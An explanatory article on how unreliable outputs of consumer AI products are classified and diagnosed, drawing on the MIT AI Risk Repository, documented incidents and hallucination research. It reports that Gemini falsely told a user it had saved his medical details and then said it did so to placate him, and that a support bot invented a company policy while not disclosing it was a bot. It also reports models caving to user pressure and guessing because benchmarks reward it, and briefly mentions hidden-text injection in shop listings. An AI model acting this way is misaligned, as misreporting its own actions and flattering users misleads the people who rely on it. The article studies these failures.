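# Unreliable AI Outputs in Consumer Products: How They Are Identified, Classified and Told Apart from Safety-Critical Failures

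## What a lack of capability or robustness is

An unreliable output is one that fails its purpose in an AI product because it is wrong, garbled, inconsistent or unusable. For instance, a clothing store's chat assistant tells a shopper that a jacket is waterproof when the product page lists it as only water-resistant. Search engines, phones, online shops and customer-service lines now run software that can fail in this way. Researchers who catalogue AI risks classify such failures as "lack of capability or robustness", a category that also includes a hospital system putting patients in the wrong order for treatment.

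### How a generative system produces an output

The store's assistant is a generative system, meaning software that uses a trained model to produce new text, images, audio, video or actions. The term covers the whole product, including the document search, fixed rules and interface that engineers build around the model. The model is a very large mathematical function. Its developers trained it by running it on an enormous body of examples and adjusting its numbers, called parameters, until its outputs resembled the examples.

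The software in a text system cuts the request into tokens (words or parts of words) and feeds them to the model, usually with instructions that the store wrote and the customer never sees. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

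The probabilities reflect which words tend to follow which in the training examples and, after later training, which answers people preferred. Neither guarantees truth, so a fluent sentence can be false. A hallucination is a plausible statement from a model that is false or unsupported by its sources. Many products reduce the problem by grounding, in which the software retrieves relevant documents, here the product page, and adds them to the input so that the model can base its answer on them. The model can still wrongly answer yes if the search finds the wrong page, or if it finds the right page but the model gives the wrong word a high probability anyway.

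The same question can get different answers because many products choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model computes. Suppose the model is asked about the jacket and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.3 and "Partly" 0.1. Software that always took the most likely token would start with "Yes" every time. Many products use random choice because text made only of the most likely tokens tends to be flat and repetitive. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and about three customers in ten get an answer that begins with "No". At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and only about two in ten do. The model computes the probabilities for each later token from the text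 so far, so an answer that begins with "Yes" is likely to continue with a sentence about heavy rain. "No" is the right answer in this example, so the lower temperature makes the assistant more consistent but also more often wrong.

An image generator typically starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a picture, so new noise gives a new picture. Even without randomness, a product's output can change because the documents it retrieves have changed, the earlier conversation differs from customer to customer, or the provider has replaced the model without notice. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that the product is reliable. If an assistant gets a question right nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, the chance that five customers all get the right answer is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

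### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The heading "lack of capability or robustness" comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. In *The AI Risk Repository*, published in *Patterns*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it and say it was needed because writers on AI risk use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem. "Privacy", for example, may refer to a model that leaks personal details from its training data, or to freedom from government surveillance.

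The MIT AI Risk Repository began with a systematic search that returned 17,288 unique articles. Two reviewers screened these by title and abstract, using machine-learning software to bring up the likeliest candidates, and stopped after 7,945 under a stopping rule. Of the 91 documents then read in full, 43 qualified, and expert recommendations had added 31 more by December 2025. The resulting 74 frameworks are papers and reports that classify AI risks across many sectors. The team copied 1,725 risks from them, keeping as close as possible to the original wording. The first version, released in August 2024, held about 770 categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

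The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment, when the product reaches end users. The Domain Taxonomy sorts the risks by type of hazard or harm into seven domains, such as misinformation or privacy and security, which are divided into 24 subdomains. Lack of capability or robustness is subdomain 7.3, in the domain "AI system safety, failures & limitations".

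The subdomain is broad, probably in part because the team created it for risks that fit nowhere else. They started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues and changed it wherever risks from the database did not fit. In a trial batch of 100 risks, those that did not fit were most often about system safety, failures and limitations, or security vulnerabilities. The 2022 taxonomy covered false or poor-quality text but had no general category for systems that work badly, so the team added one.

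Slattery and colleagues define 7.3 as covering AI systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions", and so make errors that can have "significant consequences, especially in critical applications or areas that require moral reasoning". The repository's public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, uses the same words. A longer description in the paper's supplement defines it more broadly, as any failure of an AI system to fulfil its intended purpose. The answer about the jacket clearly fits the longer description. It fits the shorter one less well, because the conditions were ordinary and the worst likely result is that a shopper gets wet.

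The coding also has limits. One reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team when it seemed necessary, and assigned risks that touched several subdomains to the one that seemed most relevant. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

### Four situations in which a system fails

Slattery and colleagues identify from the literature four main situations in which a system does not perform as expected. Their examples are far removed from consumer products, but each situation has an everyday equivalent.

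In the simplest case, the system lacks a skill that the task needs, or has it only weakly. An image generator that cannot spell will put letter-like shapes on a birthday card where the name should be, and rewording the request produces more of the same. Slattery and colleagues focus here on moral reasoning. For example, software that schedules patients for treatment might be efficient but ignore fairness. A milder consumer example would be a travel company's assistant that answers a message about a trip to a funeral with a cheerful offer of a beach holiday.

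A system can also meet conditions that its training did not cover. Engineers call these "out of distribution", where the distribution is the range of data used in training. A phone feature trained only on printed receipts may get the total wrong on a handwritten bill from a market stall. A shop's AI assistant, asked about a phone released after the assistant's training ended, may describe last year's phone instead. Slattery and colleagues give two reasons for these failures: either the system never learned the skill from its training data, or it learned it in a fragile form that does not carry over to messier conditions. In the first case, the failure is hard to tell from a plain lack of capability.

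Other failures occur when something corrupts the input. A voice assistant sets a timer for fifty minutes instead of fifteen because the tap was running. A blurred photograph of a label or an order number with a missing digit can cause similar errors. Slattery and colleagues also include hostile inputs here, such as hidden text in a seller's listing that steers a shopping assistant towards the item, although the repository has another subdomain for attacks on AI systems.

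Finally, the fault may lie in the design. A product can fail even with a good model if engineers have connected it to last year's returns policy, or if the interface cuts off long answers before the sentence that states an exception. Slattery and colleagues include undetected bugs in this category, along with poor choices of algorithm or model architecture and a lack of safeguards against uses that the designers did not intend. They mention addictive products as one possible result, though this goes well beyond what most people would call a bug.

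None of the four situations specifically covers the randomness in how software picks its next word. Slattery and colleagues list this randomness elsewhere as a common source of false information, along with noisy training data, outdated knowledge and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) that encourages a model to agree with its users. Someone trying to classify the jacket answer may therefore find that none of the four situations fits well, or that two do.

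### Capability against robustness

Capability is what a system can do under ordinary conditions. Robustness is how well that performance holds when inputs or conditions change. Suppose voice assistant A carries out 95% of spoken commands correctly in a quiet room and 70% in a noisy one. Its capability is high but its robustness is poor, because its error rate rises sixfold, from 5% to 30%. Voice assistant B gets 80% right in the quiet room and 78% in the noisy one, so it is less capable but much more robust.

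| Share of commands carried out correctly (invented figures) | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 95% | 80% |
| Noisy room | 70% | 78% |
| Home where 80% of commands come in quiet | 90% | 79.6% |
| Home where 20% of commands come in quiet | 75% | 78.4% |

Assistant A is better for households that give more than about 35% of their commands in quiet conditions, and assistant B is better for those below that share. A test in a quiet laboratory would put A ahead by 15 points, which would mislead a family with a loud kitchen.

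Of the four situations, a missing skill is a lack of capability, while unfamiliar conditions and disturbed inputs mostly test robustness. A design fault can reduce either. The distinction depends on which conditions someone chooses to count as ordinary. A running tap is a very ordinary condition for a gadget sold as a kitchen helper, so a buyer could fairly treat 70% as the measure of A's capability.

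### Trivial and critical failures under one heading

The short definition of 7.3 emphasises critical applications, but the subdomain has no lower limit on severity. The misspelt birthday card gets the same code as the badly ordered list of patients, although the card is a quality defect, a failure whose worst plausible result is annoyance, lost time or a small loss of money, and the list could be a safety-critical failure, the kind that can lead to death, injury or serious damage. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely each risk is or its severity (how bad the resulting harm would be), and they list this among the limitations of their work.

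The gap became clear when others applied the classification to real events. An automated tool now uses the MIT categories to sort entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that the tool also has its own severity scale because the MIT domains describe types of risk rather than types of harm, and so have no specific categories for physical injury, financial loss or damage to property.

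For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate the severity of all 24 subdomains. They observe that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. Lack of capability or robustness (7.3) was not among the five subdomains with the highest expected severity. Even so, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 5% for every subdomain, in a scenario with practical safeguards in place. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over 100 billion dollars in losses. Saeri and colleagues point out that these figures are averages of opinion. The experts presumably had hospitals and power grids in mind, so the figures are no guide to the risk from a chat assistant in a clothing store.

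Slattery and colleagues found that 56% of the documents in their repository include a risk of this type, behind only unfair discrimination (63%) and cyberattacks and weapons (60%). The subdomain (7.3) holds 8% of the coded risks, roughly 120 entries, which ties it with exposure to toxic content as the largest of the 24 subdomains. In 72% of its entries the harm is unintended, and 66% attribute the harm to the AI system rather than to a person. These percentages measure how much attention the risk receives, not how often products fail. They also excluded frameworks about a single sector or a very specific tool, such as a list of chatbot errors in retail.

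Subdomain 7.3 ranks higher still in counts of real events. On the AI Incident Database's page for the MIT classification, it accounts for 253 of 988 classified incidents, about a quarter and more than any other subdomain. The classification is automatic, and the database's description of the taxonomy is marked as provisional. The database also includes only events that somebody noticed, which leaves out most wrong answers about products such as jackets. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*, the proportion of reported incidents that the tool attributes to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the proportion involving fraud and scams rose. The number of capability failures may well have grown even though their share shrank.

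## How bad outputs look in consumer products

Few wrong answers from AI shopping assistants and search engines reach an incident database, so anyone who sees one usually has to start with a plain description of it. The description should cover what the person asked for, what the product produced and what it should have produced. The cause and seriousness can wait, because an early guess at either can bias the rest of the account.

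Bad outputs in consumer products are often hard to notice. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), people easily catch obvious hallucinations but miss errors in plausible citations, mostly correct summaries and confident answers. Some replies are visibly broken, but a customer can catch an invented company rule only by asking the company.

### Garbled text and muddled recaps

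On 20 February 2024 ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. Some replies started sensibly and then turned into unrelated words, others switched between English and Spanish, and some repeated a phrase over and over. OpenAI fixed the problem by the next day and blamed a bug it had introduced while optimising the system. Users could see that these replies were useless without knowing the right answer, and could show the fault with a screenshot.

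Repetition is harder to spot when each message makes sense by itself, because a record of any one message would not show it. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, quotes Melanie Warrick, co-founder of the startup Fight Health Insurance, who kept getting the same error from the coding assistant Cursor. She wrote to its support and several times received the same canned reply, which she thought was probably AI-generated. The error never cleared, and she stopped using the product.

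A generated video can look polished and still be wrong. In December 2025 Amazon took down an AI-generated recap of the first season of the Prime Video series *Fallout* after viewers pointed out that the narration placed a scene from 2077 in the 1950s. The series gives its future a 1950s look, so the mistake was easiest to catch for viewers who knew the story well and least needed a recap. Someone who had never watched the series would have had no reason to doubt the date.

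### Misheard and mishandled orders

A voice-ordering system has to turn speech into text, match the text to menu items and enter those items on the till. The customer sees only the order on the screen and, later, the contents of the bag, so someone who gets the wrong food cannot tell which step failed.

McDonald's tested voice ordering with IBM from 2021 until June 2024, when the system was in more than 100 US drive-throughs. Morris (2024), in *McDonald’s just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*, describes TikTok videos of confused customers getting things they hadn't asked for, such as nine sweet teas and two pats of butter. One customer wanted a large water and a cup of ice cream and ended up arguing about a ketchup packet. Food Network's *McDonald’s Pulls the Plug on A.I. Drive-Through Ordering* quotes another, who complained that the system had added bacon to their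 ice cream. Techlicious' *McDonald’s quietly tests AI drive-thru ordering at 5 Chicago locations* (2026) recounts a 2023 video in which the system kept adding chicken nuggets while the customers told it to stop.

Calling all of these "wrong orders" would hide whether the customer could correct the mistake. The bacon is a single wrong item, which a customer can normally fix by saying no. Saying no did not work with the nuggets, or for Alex Susskind, a Cornell University professor who studies restaurant operations, when he phoned a local pizzeria for one large pizza, half pepperoni and half plain cheese. He told Sataua (2026), in *Who's taking your fast food order?*, that an AI phone assistant kept insisting he wanted two pizzas, however often he corrected it. He could not easily reach a person, so he went to the restaurant, where employees told him that the system had a bug, which the restaurant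 later fixed. A good record of that call would list the first misunderstanding and the failed corrections separately, because fixing one would not necessarily fix the other.

McDonald's did not give the errors as its reason for ending the IBM test. It told Fortune that the test was meant to find out whether voice ordering could simplify work for staff and give customers a faster, better experience, and that the work with IBM had made it confident that voice ordering would be part of its restaurants' future. In an email Morris cites, Mason Smoot, chief restaurant officer for McDonald's USA, mentioned "successes to date" and a wish to look at other voice-ordering systems. Morris writes that it is unclear whether the test made service any faster. The videos show that some orders went badly wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because customers are much more likely to post a mistake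 such as bacon on ice cream than a correct order.

McDonald's is trying again with ArchIQ, a system it developed with Google that includes a drive-through assistant franchise owners call Archy. When Techlicious wrote about it, Archy was running at five restaurants in the Chicago area. A franchise owner in the trial claimed on X that Archy had handled over a million transactions, about 90% of them without human intervention, but McDonald's had not confirmed the figures. In October 2026, Sataua reported a claim that Archy is accurate more than 90% of the time.

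The share of drive-through orders completed without staff is a different measure from order accuracy. An order can go through without staff and still include the wrong drink, and an employee can step in even when the system has recognized everything correctly, perhaps because the driver has a question about allergies.

Taco Bell, which belongs to Yum! Brands, expanded its AI voice ordering from more than 100 US locations in late 2024 to more than 500 by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction*. After about two million orders, with glitches, delays and a lot of mockery on social media, the chain began to rethink where it should use AI and where people do better. The best-known episode was a prank order for 18,000 cups of water.

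That prank is awkward to describe as a bad output because, if the system heard the number correctly, it carried out the request as given. It had no check on whether a driver actually wanted 18,000 cups of water. The expected output here is a question or a handover to an employee, and a record that left this out would show a system doing what the customer asked. Taco Bell kept the technology, which is in more than 890 restaurants in 38 states, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion*.

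The figures on how often employees step in during AI orders are hard to reconcile. The Next Web, in an article that favours the supplier Hi Auto, cites a 2025 study in which mystery shoppers saw employees intervene in 30% of AI orders at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's, against 3% at Bojangles, a Hi Auto customer. At Taco Bell, that would mean the AI handled about 70% of orders alone. But according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half*, mystery shoppers for a 2026 report found that AI completed only 40% of orders without employees at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, double the previous year's rate. The two studies covered different sets of chains and probably also counted interventions differently.

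Some orders fail even though the system has made no mistake. Burger King's vice president of brand technologies, Chakri Somisetti, told a conference in September 2026 that some customers drive off because they do not want to talk to a bot, according to Entrepreneur's *Burger King Is Rethinking AI Drive-Thrus*. The chain is still testing voice ordering at 50 to 70 restaurants and is building a way for customers to choose a human. Sales data may not distinguish customers who avoid the bot from those who leave after it repeatedly gets their order wrong.

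### Stale facts and old jokes

In late May 2025, people who asked Google whether the year was 2025 could get the answer that it was still 2024. The answer came from AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results, and Google corrected it after press reports. That mistake was easy to catch. An assistant that gives last year's opening hours or an expired discount makes the same kind of error, but the customer may not find out until they try to visit or buy something.

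AI Overviews produced the best-known bad answer of this kind in May 2024, soon after Google opened the feature to everyone in the United States. When a user asked how to stop cheese sliding off pizza, it suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. Readers soon found a very similar suggestion in an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit.

Google first responded that such examples came from uncommon searches. At the end of the month Liz Reid, its head of Search, admitted in a blog post that some overviews had been odd or inaccurate. She said Google was restricting its use of forum posts where they could give misleading advice.

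Someone wrote the glue advice as a joke, so the answer differs from an invented fact. It was a bad output because Google's product presented the joke as a recipe tip. A reader who looked for a source would have found one, so checking whether an answer has a source is a weaker test than it seems. The episode dates from 2024 and is poor evidence of what Google shows today.

Reid also warned that people were sharing faked screenshots of AI Overviews alongside real ones. Screenshots are easy to forge, so for anyone collecting cases, a shared link to the conversation or a screen recording is better evidence, along with the exact time of the search.

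### Invented records and answers that change

In 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, had told a user about family messages that did not exist. Google called this a fabrication and denied that it was a data leak.

Both explanations would have seemed possible to the user. An assistant that describes private messages may have invented them, or it may have taken them from someone's account. The user can search the phone and ask the relatives concerned, and if nobody sent such messages, invention becomes much more likely. The messages could still have come from a stranger's account, and the user has to rely on Google to rule that out because the user cannot check Google's logs.

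A case from August 2026 began with a detail that was apparently real. eWeek's *Did Google AI Leak Unreleased Game Content From a Private Doc?* describes how a player asked Google's AI-powered Search about future content in a small game called Operation Octo and received the name "Vantage Tripod". The developer, Klub Kofta Studio, recognised it as an unreleased character's name. The studio said the name had never been public, was not yet in the game's data and existed in a Google Doc. The player had reportedly used a private browser session.

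When asked for a source, the AI replied that it had made the name up. The player could not get the name again, and when the technology site TechRadar tried, its search found only the public Reddit discussion of the case. A first answer may be hard to repeat because the software picks its words partly at random. Here the search results had also changed, since the developer's complaint had put the name on the public web. Getting "Vantage Tripod" from the AI after that would not have confirmed the original error.

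According to RBC-Ukraine's *Gemini міг злити приватні дані з Google Docs*, Google denied scanning private content in Drive or Docs to train its underlying models and said that links to documents can enter its databases only if someone has made them public. The developer insisted that nobody else had received the document. Google's denial, as reported there, is mainly about training, so how the name reached the answer is still open to some dispute.

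A second developer, who goes by kallico, reported something similar. She asked Gemini for ideas for her game and found that they matched her private design document almost completely. She put the same questions to Claude, a rival model from Anthropic with no access to Google's services, and got generic ideas. This was a sensible control because it tested whether the questions alone were enough to produce the matching ideas. But she made only one comparison, with a different model, and judged the match herself.

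eWeek concludes that the evidence does not confirm a leak, and that seems right. How surprising the name is depends heavily on the player's exact question, because one that already mentioned tripods would make the match much less impressive. The two reports do not even agree on the product, which is AI-powered Search in one and Gemini in the other. "An answer that matched an unpublished name and could not be reproduced" is about as far as a description can safely go.

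### Invented company policy

The customer-service case that writers cite most often is the Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a bereaved passenger about refunds. The second involves Cursor, the coding assistant that Warrick gave up on, which is made by a startup called Anysphere. In April 2025 programmers noticed that Cursor was logging them out when they switched computers. Some wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam" saying that the logouts were expected behaviour. According to eWeek, the email said that Cursor worked with one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

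No such rule existed, and Sam was an AI system. The logouts came from an ordinary fault in how Cursor managed login sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The same customers therefore encountered two failures, and only the invented rule was an AI output. The login fault made the rule more convincing, because one-device limits are common in paid software and such a limit would exactly explain the logouts.

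A customer had little chance of catching the error alone. The published terms would not have mentioned the rule, but a reader might reasonably have assumed it was too new to be there. The email came from the company's support address, and the name Sam did not suggest a bot. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised the company for not telling users that its support agent was a bot. The story spread on Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News before the company corrected the error.

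Cursor co-founder Michael Truell replied on Reddit, "We have no such policy," according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). He told customers they were free to use Cursor on several machines and blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He also apologised and said the company was investigating the logouts. Cursor did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

The cost of the episode is uncertain. Goldman describes a wave of cancellations, based on reports from the developer community, but gives no number. Anysphere's annual revenue had reached 100 million dollars, so a few dozen cancellations would barely affect it, though the publicity might.

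PYMNTS would call Sam's rule a confabulation, a plausible answer that fills a gap in the system's knowledge, and would reserve "hallucination" for false outputs such as a wrong number or a made-up citation. The usual definition of hallucination covers both. The distinction depends on what happened inside the system, which a customer reading Sam's email cannot see.

### A form for recording a bad output

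The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* page has a short but usable summary of the incident. It gives the month, the product, the company, the invented policy and the reported cancellations, and uses words such as "allegedly" and "reportedly" where the evidence is second-hand. The summary lacks the customer's exact question and the version of the model behind Sam, which somebody trying to reproduce or diagnose the failure would want.

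A seven-field form covers most of what a later reader would need. The table shows the form completed for a February 2026 case in which Gemini gave Joe D., a retired software tester, a false answer about his medical information. The case is a good example because the model version is known, which is unusual.

| Field | What to write | Joe D. and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The app or device, and the feature within it | Google's Gemini chat assistant |
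| Request | The exact words, plus anything earlier in the conversation that matters | Whether Gemini had stored his medical information for future use; he had told it about his complex post-traumatic stress disorder and partial blindness |
| Output | The exact words, with the date and time | That it had "verified and locked" the data into its memory |
| Model version | The name on the screen, or "unknown" | Gemini 3 Flash |
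| Expected output | The right answer, and how the recorder knows it | That it had not saved the information; the chat later conceded this |
| User's action | What the person did next | Kept questioning it, then reported the answer to Google |
| Consequence | What happened as a result, or "none known" | No known harm; Google classed the answer as a matter for product feedback |

The expected output is the field people are most likely to skip, perhaps because it seems obvious. Filling it in requires the recorder to explain how they know the output was wrong. Joe D. relied partly on the chat itself, which is weak evidence because a system that has just given one false answer can give another. A better check would be to ask about the medical details in a new conversation, or to look at the list of saved memories if the product has one.

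The same caution applies to Gemini's account of its own behaviour. The headline of Digital Watch's *Google’s Gemini admitted lying to placate a user* comes from a reply in which Gemini described its false answer as an attempt to placate Joe D. Practically Networked quotes more of the reply, including Gemini's claim that it gave the answer because it was "optimized for Alignment", which it explained as trying to be what the user wants. The model generated this apparent confession in the same way as the original false answer, from the conversation so far, and by then Joe D. was pressing it to explain itself. The reply therefore belongs in the record as a second output, as does the AI's statement that it had invented "Vantage Tripod".

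Joe D.'s theory was that the model's tendency to agree with users had overridden its safety protocols. He reported the problem through Google's reward programme for AI security flaws because he expected ordinary support channels to do nothing. According to Highload's *В Google не вважають проблемою, що Gemini іноді бреше користувачам*, Google replied that his report was outside the programme and described one of the most common issues people send to it. Google excludes misleading or factually wrong content within a user's own session from the programme and directs people to report it as product feedback.

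The consequence entry for Joe D. should be "none known", though that could change. A person with failing sight who believes an assistant has saved his medical details may not repeat them the next time he asks it for advice.

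## Finding the cause of a bad output

The same wrong answer can have several causes. When a store's assistant calls a water-resistant jacket waterproof, the model may have no information about the jacket, an oddly worded question may have caused the error, the search may have fetched the page for a different jacket, or a server may have malfunctioned. Customers cannot look inside the product, but they can change one thing at a time, such as the wording or the model, and see whether the error goes away. The results are easier to interpret if they know roughly how each kind of fault arises.

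### Missing knowledge and skill

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues explain factual errors through the two stages of training. Pretraining fits a model to a huge body of text, producing a base model. In post-training, developers refine it, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

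Their argument links producing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false but plausible ones picked at random. A researcher can use a base model to take this test by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements, and rejecting it otherwise. Let C be the share of the test that this method gets wrong, V the number of valid statements, and G the share of the model's own output that is false. Then

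G ≥ 2C − V/E − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the gap between the share of accepted statements in its output and their share in the training text. If δ and V/E are small, the model produces falsehoods at least about twice as often as the method fails the test.

If the method wrongly accepts a share a of the false statements, it accepts a × E of them, each with a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least a of the model's output. If it also wrongly rejects a share b of the true statements, counted by how often they occur in the training text, then rejected statements make up at least b − δ of the output. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/E, so valid ones account for at most V/E of this, and the rest is false. In total, at least a + b − V/E − δ of the output is false, and a + b equals 2C because each half of the test counts equally.

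A question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the training text always answers such questions with a date and the model has no information about this person, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the method rejects every date. It gets all the false statements right and all the true ones wrong, which makes C one half, and δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 99.5% for the model. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

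Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down would make the model fit the text better, and training is a search for such improvements. Errors are therefore a normal result of pretraining, but they are not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

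Whether a model can give a fact correctly depends largely on how often the fact appears in the training text. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and large models seldom get it wrong. A less famous person's may appear once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues use the number of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how many never appear, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species logged only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

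The full version of this bound subtracts some corrections, the largest of which shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Under the published formula, the 20% falls to about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million, so the rule of thumb suits only very large training sets. It also assumes that the facts follow no pattern. This is roughly true of opening hours and prices, since a small shop's closing time can't be predicted from its name.

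Other errors occur because the model does a task badly, however much text it was trained on. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models answered as high as 6 and 7. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies mainly in DeepSeek-V3, assuming that both models had similar training data.

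A bad output can also come from errors in the training text, which a model can repeat, or from a problem that is too hard for any computer, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message.

A missing fact often produces a different plausible answer each time, as with the three birthdays. A missing skill tends to affect every question of the same type, so an assistant that miscounts the letters in one word will probably miscount them in others. But DeepSeek-V3's letter count also changed between trials, so a changing answer does not prove that the model lacked a fact.

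### Why models guess instead of declining

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training, rather than saying "I don't know", because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though possibly less than for a passable answer with invented details.

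They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points.

| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 | Better choice under the penalty |
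|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | Decline |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.20 | Decline |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | Answer |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, apparently by mistake, since that penalty would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence. They also admit that the penalty should ideally reflect the likely real-world harm, but that this is impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user.

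This part of the theory has less evidence than the formula for pretraining. Kalai and colleagues survey the benchmarks and prove that guessing raises scores, but they do not train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) criticises a related gap in their work, which names both missing ability and the reward for guessing as causes without separating them empirically. This pre-registered study, whose researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods in advance, compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model's ability is about the same for both, but an honest reply differs, so differences in the model's behaviour should reflect incentives more than ability. The researchers present the study as a complement to the theory, not a correction.

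A user has no good way to make the same separation. Telling a product to answer only if it knows may not help, since DeepSeek-V3 gave its three wrong birthdays under that instruction.

Theorists are also still working on how often models must hallucinate. Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) showed that a well-calibrated model must hallucinate about as often as new text contains facts missing from the training text. According to *Innovation* (2026), one version of this lower bound has an error term that grows with the amount of training text, so with enough text the bound no longer rules out any hallucination rate. The paper derives new bounds to complement it.

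Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the range of valid output. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) extends this type of analysis to generators that may keep making errors at a limited rate, and shows that raising the limit always makes more collections of languages possible to generate. These results concern idealised languages, so they help explain why errors persist but not why an assistant got a particular jacket wrong.

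### Unfamiliar and disturbed input

Sometimes a system can do a task but fails on a particular version of the request. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. The question may be rare in training text, so some models may get it wrong even though they can compare ordinary weights.

A model's answer can depend on how a claim is framed as well as on its content. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports on a study by the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, that put more than three million queries to 20 models. The models accepted false medical claims more readily when these appeared to come from doctors than from social media. If a claim is equally false in both versions, a difference in the answers must come from the framing.

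Pressure from the user can also change an answer. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) and the Georgia Institute of Technology asked models more than 40,000 questions about 1,000 highly rated films and 1,000 popular novels. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, each model had to produce true and false statements, check them, and then respond again after a nudge from the user. None was fully consistent with itself. The project's leader, Ashique KhudaBukhsh, said some of the models "caved really badly". In Stuff (2026), the team ranks Claude most resistant, followed fairly closely by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind. The team does not know why some models resist better, or whether the results apply to messier subjects than films and novels.

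Long conversations add another problem, because the software usually sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one. Jordan Rodriguez, Marvin Slepian and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested this in a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*. They wrote 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated them to seven models up to 50 times.

According to figures in Financial Express, GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions, which the researchers call conversational drift. In 34 of 100 sequences, it rejected a statement, accepted it and then rejected it again, which they call reverberation. Across the seven models, the share of false statements affirmed under repetition ranged from about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5.

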